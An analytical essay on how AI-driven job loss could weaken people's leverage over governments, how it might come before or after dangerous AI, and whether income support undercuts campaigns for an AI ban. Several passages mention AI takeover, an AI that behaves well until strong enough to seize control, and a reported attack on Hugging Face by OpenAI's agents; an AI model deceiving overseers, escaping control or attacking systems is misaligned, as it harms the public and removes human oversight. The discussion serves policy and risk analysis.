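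But oil states vary a great deal in how their people fare. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog comparing Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

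Eibl and Hertog found that autocrats who faced a credible threat of revolt tended to build welfare states, as happened in Oman. This finding supports the idea that people do better when they have bargaining power, but it also shows that they can have some even when their labor isn't needed. Drago and Laine expect surveillance and cheap armed drones to make threats of revolt much less credible.

Norway is the best counterexample. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and its people are among the healthiest and richest in the world. Drago and Laine accept that good government alone broke the resource curse there. They reply that Norway already had a stable democracy and an honest civil service when it found oil, and that few countries have both. They also cite a 2019 study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but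 those that were already fairly democratic did not. That finding is more encouraging than they suggest, since many of the countries where AI could soon replace office workers are established democracies. But Norway still needs its nurses and engineers, and about 70% of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, so its example can't show what would happen to a democracy that needed almost nobody's work.

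Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They think the curse will have taken hold once AI supplies a share similar to that of oil or mining in these countries. But Norway and the Congo have nearly the same share and are very different countries, so we can learn little from the share unless we also know how well a country's institutions work.

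The comparison with oil states is also easy to exaggerate. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child health. They also advise governments to pass AI-use taxes while those governments still have a reason to care about their citizens. That advice doesn't depend on the poverty claim, and Norway's history supports it, because the country had good institutions before it had oil money.

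### A household that keeps its income

Suppose a couple earns $90,000 a year. One of them schedules deliveries for a supermarket chain, and the other processes benefit claims for the state government. They pay $15,000 in tax and live on the remaining $75,000. AI then takes over both jobs, and the government starts paying the couple $75,000 a year, tax-free. They can buy everything they bought before, but they can no longer withhold their labor or the tax they paid on their wages.

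| What the couple can withhold | While they work | After AI replaces them |
|---|---|---|
| Work | They can strike or quit, and deliveries and claims run late | They have no work to withhold |
| Tax | $15,000 a year | Nothing |
| Cooperation | The claims officer can refuse to apply an unlawful rule | The software applies it |
| Spending | They can boycott a shop | They still can, while the payments continue |
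| Votes | They can vote against the government | They still can |

Although one couple never had much power, a million such couples did. If they had all stopped work, the government would have lost $15 billion a year in tax, and their employers would have struggled to operate. Now they cannot put that pressure on anyone. The government spends $75 billion a year on them and would save money by paying them less. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as a shift in economic leverage from these people to the state.

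*When The Future Doesn't Need Us* describes job loss from AI as the loss of a veto over rulers. However rich or well armed rulers are, they have always needed other people, who could stop contributing. The essay says that people who worry about AI taking jobs think mainly of poverty and a loss of meaning, and that more of them should worry about losing this veto.

The couple is still better off with the payment. They lost their bargaining power when AI took their jobs, and without the $75,000 they would have no income either. The payment also keeps them as customers, so shops still have a reason to stock what they want. But it makes them dependent on a government that has less reason to listen to them, which is why Kulveit and colleagues say that redistribution shifts the problem from the economy to the state.

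Drago and Laine doubt that many governments would make such payments. A country that taxed its AI companies heavily enough to fund a basic income might fall behind countries that did not.

The difficulty depends on how many people AI replaces, and for how long. If a tenth of workers lose their jobs and most find new ones within a year, the rest can still strike, and the government still needs almost everyone's taxes. Unemployment insurance and wage insurance therefore raise little concern of this kind, while a basic income for a population that nobody wants to employ would raise a great deal. Legislators could make the payments harder to cut by writing them into a constitution or by giving people a stake in AI companies, which is one argument for public ownership of AI.

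### Voters and pensioners

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, treats people's continued ability to vote as a large part of the answer to gradual disempowerment. It proposes redistribution for people who lose their jobs and leaves other kinds of disempowerment to politics, because humans will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) replies that people could keep their voting rights while actual power moved elsewhere. Officials lose some of the expertise and standing they would need to challenge AI each time it bypasses them. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. Voters could replace those politicians, but the new ones would probably consult the same systems.

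This argument shows only that elections could stop affecting policy, not that this is likely. Ministers already rely on experts whose work they do not fully understand, and policy still changes when a government loses an election. The more serious worry is that a government could lose an election and refuse to leave office. Soldiers and officials can refuse to serve such a government, but AI systems that had replaced them might obey it.

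Pensioners show that people can have political power without working. *Won't basic income give too much power to whomever distributes it?* notes that older Americans already had a public pension through Social Security and health insurance through Medicare when the government added drug coverage through Medicare Part D. The article argues that they got this coverage because they vote in large numbers and have time for politics.

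People who live on public payments are not necessarily powerless, and displaced workers who voted as reliably as pensioners might protect their benefits for a long time. But today the economy still depends on workers, who pay for pensioners' benefits, often have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. If nearly everyone lived on public payments, pensioners and the unemployed would have no such allies.

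### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that accounts like this one describe a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the slide. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over new technology, so a trend can stall or reverse. He does not find this especially reassuring, because he thinks the fear of powerful AI could cause major social conflict before such AI exists.

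Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist. They argue that resistance in one area would meet pressure from all the others. For example, voters might demand job protections while companies spend AI profits on fighting them. The bills and protests of 2026 suggest that Jedlička is right about how people react. But they came while employers and governments still needed people, so they are weak evidence of what protest could achieve later.

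Another objection concerns who would end up in charge. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that humans could lose power without AI deliberately seeking it, but argues that this would still require misaligned AI. If AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, the owners would keep their power and a few people would rule the rest. Duvenaud disagrees because he thinks competition could push even the owners into decisions none of them would choose. The couple in the example would have lost their leverage either way, so it might make little difference to them who was right.

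A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, raised a more basic doubt. The commenter argued that by the time AI can run the whole economy, it must already be dangerously capable, and companies that understand little about how it works will not be able to control it. The commenter therefore found it hard to worry about jobs. On this view, gradual disempowerment may be possible in principle but would never have time to finish.

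### Whether "existential" is the right word

People can object that an existential catastrophe ought to mean something worse than living comfortably without influence. Bostrom's definition covers more than extinction, but it requires a permanent and drastic loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment that people survive as an existential catastrophe only if they lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and permanently lack any realistic way to get it back. Handing decisions to machines does not meet these conditions by itself, since people often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules.

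By this test, mass unemployment is not an existential catastrophe, even if it lasts for decades. Jobless voters who could still elect a government to shut down the data centers would have kept their influence, however badly they lived. Only the end of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe would qualify. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by 80,000 Hours for people choosing careers, calls that outcome potentially existential and says that people disagree about how serious the problem is.

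Permanence is the hardest part of the claim to establish. Kulveit and colleagues reason that bad regimes fell in the past partly because they needed people, so a regime that needs nobody might never fall. This is plausible, but it is an inference about a situation that has never occurred. Rule by a few AI owners is a borderline case because humans would still be in control. If nobody could ever remove the owners, though, it might match Bostrom's description of a bad future that cannot be fixed.

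### Collapse instead of slow decline

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a different way job loss could contribute to catastrophe. She calls an existential risk decisive if it comes from one abrupt event, such as the takeover in *AI 2027*, and accumulative if smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on existential risk, counts only a single decisive event as an existential catastrophe, and Kasirzadeh thinks this leaves out a real danger.

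She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. A universal basic income has fallen short, partly because companies resisted the taxes it required. AI has also spread propaganda, made household devices easy to hack, and given governments enormous surveillance powers. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another cannot organize a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

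In Kasirzadeh's scenario institutions break down, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions will run smoothly without people. A basic income that worked would probably make the collapse Kasirzadeh describes less likely, since fewer people would already be desperate when the electricity failed. It would do much less about the loss of influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and uses COVID-19 to show how quickly a local crisis can become global. The pandemic is good evidence that crises spread, but it doesn't show that the world would fail to recover. Job loss is only one of several problems in her scenario, and the cyberattack might have been disastrous without it. The scenario is better evidence that job loss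 could contribute to a catastrophe than that it could cause one on its own.

### Job loss as a risk factor

A more modest claim is that economic disruption makes other dangers worse. Ord calls something an existential risk factor if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. His standard example is a war between great powers, which might not threaten humanity's survival directly but could push governments to build and use more dangerous weapons.

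Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI well below human level can already play this role. They concentrate on how it shifts power:

- **Between countries.** A race for better AI discourages safety precautions and makes cooperation harder.
- **Between governments and companies.** When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine.
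- **Between governments and citizens.** AI surveillance gives officials more knowledge of the people they govern and more power over them.

Mass unemployment would fit Ord's definition of an existential risk factor if it left governments less able to deal with dangerous AI. Amodei fears this, warning that governments may have to face the other risks amid public anger. This view doesn't require believing that voters will lose their power or that unemployment leads to extinction.

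The modest claim can still justify a lot of effort. Suppose severe job loss has a 40% chance of happening and would raise the chance of an existential catastrophe from 10% to 12%. Preventing it would then lower the overall chance of catastrophe by 0.8 percentage points. These figures are invented, and job loss might even lower the risk, since angry voters could force the government to restrict AI. Income support could remove much of the danger without saving any jobs if the danger comes from hardship and unrest, but it would help much less if the danger comes from companies gaining power over governments.

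### What safety researchers should study

Safety researchers have reason to consider AI's effect on work whichever version of the claim they accept. In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) criticize their field for concentrating on misuse and rogue AI, and suggest that the greatest immediate risk may be the loss of agency and dignity at work. They cite a study that found online postings for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% after ChatGPT appeared, and postings for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared. They also draw on Kulveit and colleagues' argument that replacing workers weakens people's control over society.

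Their recommendations include help for displaced workers, royalties for people whose work trains AI models, better detection of AI-generated content, and broader participation in AI policy. Most of these would be useful even if the theory of gradual disempowerment were wrong, but they would do little to stop the process it describes. A royalty would replace part of an illustrator's income, much as a benefit payment would. A right to refuse the use of her drawings would give her bargaining power, but only while AI developers still needed new human work.

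Kulveit and colleagues propose research that addresses the loss of influence more directly. They want economists to track AI's share of the economy separately from labor and capital, and to measure how many major corporate decisions AI makes. They suggest that political scientists study whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand and whether democratic processes still affect outcomes. They also suggest compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems can own, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that adopt them would sacrifice growth, and they say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of influence.

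Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. They also want developers to build defenses against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, so that governments have less reason to centralize control of AI. They oppose a global pause on AI development because they think the authority enforcing it would have dangerously concentrated power. Others who fear disempowerment may still prefer a pause, since it would probably keep employers and governments dependent on people for longer.

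## Which comes first, mass job loss or dangerous AI

Gradual disempowerment would take years, so it could run its course only if AI did not suddenly overpower people first. A campaign that recruits laid-off workers to demand limits on AI also needs the layoffs to come before dangerous AI does. Nobody yet knows which will come first.

Mass job loss might come first, while AI is still too weak to escape human control. Voters would see for themselves what AI can do, and governments would have time to build up income support and pass limits on more capable systems. Even a fairly small rise in unemployment might be enough to prompt action. In his ChinaTalk interview, Leicht said a rise of one percentage point would be politically unsustainable unless governments cushioned it, and he thought a few local cases of job loss could make AI a leading issue.

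Dangerous AI might instead come first, inside an AI company, before its customers have replaced many of their staff. Fear of job loss would not yet have built support for limits on AI, and new benefits could not stop an AI takeover. If people survived a serious incident and halted AI development in response, most job losses might come much later or not at all.

If mass job loss and dangerous AI arrived within months of each other, governments would have to handle two emergencies at once. Congressional leaders might be negotiating relief payments while deciding whether to shut down a model. That decision would be harder if hospitals and banks had already replaced staff with the model, because they could not operate without it.

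### The argument that jobs go first

Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, argue that mass automation will probably come before AI that threatens humanity. They hope to turn anger about lost jobs into support for a ban on advanced AI research, so they have to answer the objection that the anger will come too late.

One argument that job loss would come first is based on the cost of developing AI. Highly capable models require enormous investments, and investors will stop funding them unless they expect a profit. AI companies therefore have to release products along the way to show that the next investment is likely to pay off. If those products make money by doing work that people used to do, automation spreads with each generation of models. Rapid automation would then be well under way before anyone could afford to build a model that threatens humanity's survival.

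*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also uses AI companies' revenue as one way of predicting when AI will automate coding. But companies can earn a lot of money without causing mass unemployment. For example, an accountant who pays for an AI model and finishes her work faster still has her job. Even replacing most software engineers would not cause mass unemployment, because they are a small part of the workforce, but coding is one of the skills that AI companies most need to build their next model.

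Investors also pay for profits they only expect. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, when no one could yet point to mass job loss. Sterri and Skjelbred weaken their own argument when they reject a ban on deploying AI. They warn that investors could keep funding dangerous research while waiting for the ban to end. If investors would pay for models that nobody is yet allowed to use, slow automation alone would not end the funding.

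### The argument that laboratories run ahead

Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* traces the competing forecasts to disagreements about how capable AI will become and how quickly it will spread through the economy. Its spread could lag years behind its capability. An insurer that wants AI to handle claims has to connect it to old software, satisfy regulators, decide who is liable for mistakes and reorganize the remaining staff. But an AI laboratory can use a model to help design its successor as soon as the model works, before any customer has seen it.

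Job loss can come decades after machines become able to do the work, as it did for the telephone operators in Rajan's example. Sterri and Skjelbred also acknowledge that businesses seem to have adopted AI quite slowly, even though the best models could already do a large part of office work.

A company could therefore build dangerous AI even if its products had replaced few workers. Investors' need for revenue makes this less likely, but a company needs only enough paying customers to fund its next model, and that may take far fewer customers than mass unemployment would.

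### Leicht's two phases

Leicht argued in *AI & Jobs* in July 2025 that automation by AI will look normal before it looks extreme. He thinks economists who compare AI with earlier machines and people who expect it to displace nearly everyone may both be right at different times.

In the normal phase, AI does some tasks better or more cheaply than people, but people still manage the AI and do the parts of the job it can't. Some workers lose out, while others gain because customers often want much more of a task when it becomes cheaper. Services that still need people, such as nursing, also tend to become better paid relative to other services. Leicht expected this phase to begin within a year or two.

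The extreme phase begins once AI is both autonomous enough that people have nothing left to do in the fields where it works well and general enough that displaced workers have too few other fields to move to. People can then keep their jobs only by working for less than AI costs, and AI keeps getting cheaper. Leicht guessed that about five years would separate the two phases, because training AI for work with no clear right answer is difficult and political resistance would slow companies down.

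He was mainly worried about credibility. If advocates say mass displacement is imminent and employment then stays stable for several years, legislators will conclude that the advocates were wrong, just as the real danger approaches. He advised advocates to explain the sequence in advance and to support ordinary help for workers in the meantime.

If the normal phase of Leicht's timetable began in 2026 or 2027, the extreme phase would begin around 2031 or 2032. An AI that escaped human control before 2030 would then do so while the job market still looked fairly healthy. Leicht did not expect capabilities to improve that abruptly. If they did, the gap between his two phases would shrink, and mass job loss and loss of control could arrive together.

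### Capabilities in November 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress in time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled person. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated these measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart had shown time horizons doubling every four months, and the update found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

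An independent reanalysis supports the trend. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The time horizons themselves were less certain and could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

Models are weaker at work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America reported that METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. This weakness would protect many office jobs for a while. It might also delay dangerous AI, since researchers need judgment to decide which experiments to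 run.

凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a separate METR study of whether AI is already speeding up AI research. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. After October 2025, a combined test score for the company's models rose by about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about test difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed.

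Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the material might help competitors.

The study nevertheless changed some forecasts sharply. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI progress at Anthropic is now 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a point reached five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Such an AI would be so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it. In August, the team member who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

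In their forecast, AI learns to do AI research before it can do every other office job. They think the danger starts at that stage, because a company might let a research system with the wrong goals design its successors. AI that can do all white-collar work could follow within months, but employers would still need time to put it to use. The forecast therefore implies that dangerous AI comes before mass job loss, or that the two overlap.

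The forecast deserves some caution because it has moved so quickly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. In August, the most aggressive version of the team's model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration the team now believes has happened, so the model may be wrong again, in either direction.

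Others expect trouble even sooner. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts rely too heavily on benchmarks. He compared estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with data from actual work at OpenAI and Google. For the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If he is right, mass job loss and dangerous AI are both further away than the benchmarks suggest, and it is still unknown which will come first.

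### Jobs in 2026

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, revised August 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP to study millions of American workers up to June 2026. It found no evidence of widespread job loss across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

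The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, and it does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs to AI. Most of the decline was in occupations where AI does tasks in place of a person, while employment was steady or rising where AI mostly assists people.

*年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026) reports that the gap was about 15% in July 2025. The November 2025 version by Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave 16%, but it adjusted for changes at individual firms, so its figure is not directly comparable with the new 19%.

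Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early signs and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and part of the trend began before generative AI. It is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

One of those surveys, the Current Population Survey, gives a calmer picture. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used this survey, the source of the official US unemployment rate, and found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also found no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate showed no significant increase either.

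Both studies could be right. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a café instead widens the gap in the payroll study but is not unemployed. The survey also includes far fewer young graduates than ADP's records do, so it could miss a modest rise in unemployment.

Few American workers say AI has cost them a job. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers between July 30 and August 4. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. In a workforce of roughly 170 million, 3% would be about 5 million people over more than three years. But laid-off workers may not know whether AI was the reason, and the survey could not count jobs that employers never advertised.

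These findings fit Leicht's normal phase, but they would also fit a future in which his extreme phase never comes. They show little sign that employment is changing as fast as AI. The gap for young workers grew from 15% to 19% over eleven months. If AI time horizons doubled every four months, they would have become almost seven times as long in that period. The comparison is rough because the two measures have different units. But based on the evidence as of late 2026, AI could plausibly become dangerous before it causes mass unemployment.

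Job loss is also proving to be a warning that is easy to miss. Transformer quotes a report to the Federal Reserve that even modest use of AI lets some employers "skip a recruiting class of entry-level workers". This is less likely to make the news than a factory closing, because graduates who never hear back from an employer can't tell that AI was the reason.

### How long help takes to arrive

The order of events matters less if governments can react quickly. The US government did so in 2020, when President Trump signed the law creating pandemic relief payments on March 27 and the first money reached bank accounts around April 11, but other programs have taken much longer.

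Suppose severe job losses begin on January 1, 2028, a date chosen only for this example. The last column shows when a government would have had to sign each law for the first payments to arrive that day.

| Program | Signed | First payments | Time taken | Latest signing date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US relief payments | March 27, 2020 | About April 11, 2020 | 15 days | Mid-December 2027 |
| US monthly child tax credit | March 11, 2021 | July 15, 2021 | 4 months | Late August 2027 |
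| Washington State paid family and medical leave | July 2017 | January 2020 | 2½ years | July 2025 |
| US Social Security monthly pensions | August 1935 | January 1940 | Almost 4½ years | Summer 2023 |

A new program that took as long as Washington's would already be too late.

The relief payments were fast because they were simple. Most adults were due $1,200, and the tax agency already had bank details for millions of people who had filed returns. People it knew less about waited longer. In September 2020 it was still writing to about 9 million people who might be owed money but had not claimed it. Washington State, by contrast, had to register employers, collect premiums for a year before it paid anything out, and set up a system for judging claims.

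Wage insurance would be more like the Washington program. Officials would need each worker's old and new pay, and a rule about which job losses qualify. An AI-use tax would also take time, since the government would have to define AI use and find a way to measure it.

The table leaves out the time it takes to notice a crisis and pass a law. Congress acted within weeks in 2020 because nobody doubted why restaurants had closed. With AI, legislators might argue for months about the cause. The Argument points out that monthly job figures don't show why jobs were lost, so a loss of 57,000 technology jobs in a year does not mean that AI replaced 57,000 developers. If Congress took five months to agree on the cause and pass a bill, simple payments could still start in mid-June 2028. A new insurance program that took as long to set up as Washington's would start in December 2030.

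### What can wait for evidence

The most urgent preparations are those that take a long time or cannot be made after the event. Governments can settle some other policies later.

| Preparation | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Size and length of emergency payments | Yes | Congress can set them in weeks and pay arrears |
| Current payment records and working benefits software | No | Repairs during a crisis delay payments |
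| Wage insurance or an AI-use tax | Only in part | Rates can wait, but definitions and registration take years |
| Permanent basic income | Mostly | It is very expensive, and temporary payments can fill the gap |
| Data on how employers use AI | No | Nobody can measure a change without earlier figures |
| Power to inspect AI companies and stop a model | No | The first clear evidence of danger might be the loss of control itself |

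Late income support harms people, who can lose their homes while they wait, but a government can still pay what it owes, while it cannot undo a permanent loss of control over AI. A government that is equally unsure about both dangers therefore has reason to prepare for loss of control on weaker evidence than it would require for job loss. Like the comparison with insurance, this argument is stronger for cheap steps, such as training inspectors and giving them legal powers, than for an immediate pause.

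Data on how employers use AI would help with both problems. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht proposed collecting more detailed official statistics and requiring AI companies to disclose how customers use their models to automate work. In the ChinaTalk interview, he said those companies hold much of the most useful information. Their records could show whether businesses are giving AI a few tasks or a whole job, months before the difference appears in unemployment figures.

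## Whether income support weakens or strengthens the pressure to limit AI

Governments that prepare income support early can spare laid-off workers hardship. Some people who fear extinction worry that these payments could make an AI catastrophe more likely, because they might calm public anger that could otherwise force governments to restrict AI.

Sterri and Skjelbred make this argument most directly. They want a long-lasting international ban on research into more capable AI, and they think anger over lost jobs could bring one about. They count a temporary halt as a ban if it gives safety researchers more time. In a footnote, they list a basic income, labor protections and taxes on the use of AI among the policies their strategy might give people reason to oppose.

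### Waiting for an accident

Sterri and Skjelbred offer their plan as an alternative to a proposal in *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. The three philosophers think an AI accident is one of the most likely ways to get a ban, because most people will not believe in the danger until they see it. In their example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed enough to halt AI development, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the old safety technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, governments might have stopped the research in time.

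Cappelen and colleagues propose "accident leveraging", which means preparing to use any accident or near miss to secure a ban, for instance by holding the whole industry responsible instead of one careless company. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, but they add that people who take this approach seriously may have reason to prefer making companies pay for harm afterwards over licensing AI models before release, since licensing would prevent more accidents.

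The plan depends on an accident of the right size. People may ignore small accidents, which are likely. A huge one would convince everybody, but it is less likely and might leave few survivors. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, yet no government has banned cars, which kill over a million people a year.

Sterri and Skjelbred add that companies could dismiss a small accident as a glitch they can fix. A dangerous AI might also behave well until it was strong enough to take over, and so give no warning. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents weakens that objection, because it gave a clear warning without a catastrophe. It helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down, but it has not led to a ban.

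### From layoffs to a ban

Sterri and Skjelbred would use job loss as the warning instead. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI replaces workers faster than they can find or train for other jobs.
2. Some workers give up on retraining because they expect AI to take the next job too.
3. Workers in many countries become angry at the same time and see that they share a cause.
4. Unions join them, along with small businesses that rapid automation threatens, and they demand a global ban on frontier AI research.
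5. Governments freeze AI at a level where it cannot replace most people, which also keeps it from becoming powerful enough to kill them.

The speed of job losses matters most. If AI displaces people gradually, new jobs have time to appear, politicians can quiet each group with small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for failing to keep up. Anything that softens the shock could prevent the movement from forming. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion". They add that, in the short run, their argument might even be a reason to speed up automation.

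Other movements have also faced the question of whether easing a harm weakens the pressure to end its cause. Some socialists worried that welfare reforms would pacify the working class, and some animal rights campaigners worry that more humane farming will make people comfortable with eating meat.

The last step is the most doubtful, since AI could become dangerous before it replaces most workers, and angry voters might settle for limits on AI in the workplace. Sterri and Skjelbred think such limits would be worse than none if they later collapsed, because companies would release years of untested progress at once. They also admit that a labor movement might oppose AI safety research, fearing that it would lead to systems that take jobs. They hope unions would learn to distinguish safety research from work that threatens jobs.

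### The dangers they concede

Sterri and Skjelbred accept that mass unemployment could itself increase the risk of catastrophe in three ways:

- **Misuse.** Someone who wants to kill a great many people with AI needs both the technology and the skill to use it. Unemployment among highly educated people could increase the number who have the skill and are willing.
- **Authoritarian backlash.** Economic collapse could bring authoritarian or fascist governments to power, which would make an international ban harder to agree.
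- **International tension.** Unstable countries may be more likely to start a nuclear war or cause an engineered pandemic.

Sterri and Skjelbred consider slowing automation to avoid these dangers, but object that it would be hard to build a coalition for this before workers felt threatened, and that a ban on using AI would not stop research. Neither objection applies to a basic income, because a government could pay displaced workers without slowing automation or building a coalition against AI. The payments would reduce the desperation behind at least two of these dangers. So even if Sterri and Skjelbred are right about slowing automation, they still need a separate argument against relieving the hardship automation causes.

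That argument would have to show that the extra chance of a ban outweighs the extra danger. As an invented example, suppose the risk of existential catastrophe is 10% without a ban and 4% with one, and that withholding income support raises the chance of a ban from 10% to 15%.

| Policy | Chance of a ban | Risk if there is no ban | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income support | 10% | 10% | 9.4% |
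| No income support, and unrest adds no danger | 15% | 10% | 9.1% |
| No income support, and unrest adds some danger | 15% | 10.5% | 9.5% |

Withholding support lowers the overall risk by 0.3 percentage points if unrest adds no danger. If unrest raises the risk if no ban passes by more than about 0.35 points, withholding support makes a catastrophe more likely. Nobody can reliably estimate effects this small, but withholding support would certainly cause hardship. The case for it would be stronger if unrest made a ban much more likely, so it depends heavily on whether angry workers would demand one.

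### Using people's suffering

Sterri and Skjelbred call their strategy "at the very least, ethically dubious". They still think it is better than exploiting accidents, because most people accept that a firm may replace workers with machines if it gives the workers proper notice. People accept this largely because automation makes nearly everyone richer in the long run.

This defense works poorly for a campaign that hopes to stop AI before those long-run gains arrive. It also concerns what employers may do. A campaigner who opposes benefits for laid-off workers in order to keep them angry needs those workers to be miserable, while a firm that installs software to save money does not.

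Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, raises a similar objection to relying on accidents. She imagines a regulator who enforces safety rules weakly in the hope that an accident will build support for a ban. This regulator intends the harm, and so may be using the victims as a mere means to help others. A regulator who was lax only to encourage economic growth would not be using them this way, even if the same people got hurt. By the same reasoning, a senator who votes against a basic income to make the unemployed desperate is using them, while one who votes against it because of its cost is not. People who judge actions only by their results will not accept this distinction, but they still have to account for how uncertain the results are.

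The plan may also fail if people find out about it. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that nobody can lead a workers' revolt against AI after doing nothing to protect workers from it. They suggest that some safety advocates would have to speed up automation while others built alliances with labor. They leave open whether the two groups could coordinate in secret, but this seems unlikely. Any union leader who reads their paper has good reason to distrust a safety group that opposes unemployment benefits, and a leaked email could end an alliance with labor.

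### Where the anger might go

In December 2025 Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied to Sterri and Skjelbred. They know of no good example of a country permanently banning automation in an industry because of labor unrest. Unrest usually only delays automation. The Luddites, English textile workers who fought new machinery in the nineteenth century, failed. Their best exception is New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own gasoline under a law that grew out of worries about automation.

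They also doubt that unrest would spread across borders. Angry American workers have little influence over AI policy in China, and any country that refused to join a ban could expect faster economic growth. Rapid automation might even make a ban harder, because AI is harder to give up the more an economy relies on it.

The movement might also lack organizers. According to *Unions and robots*, a paper from New York University, exposure to industrial robots has reduced union membership, union activity and campaign contributions. If AI does the same to office workers, the organizations that Sterri and Skjelbred rely on would shrink when they were needed. But the decline might be less steep where AI threatens people who still have their jobs and can join a union.

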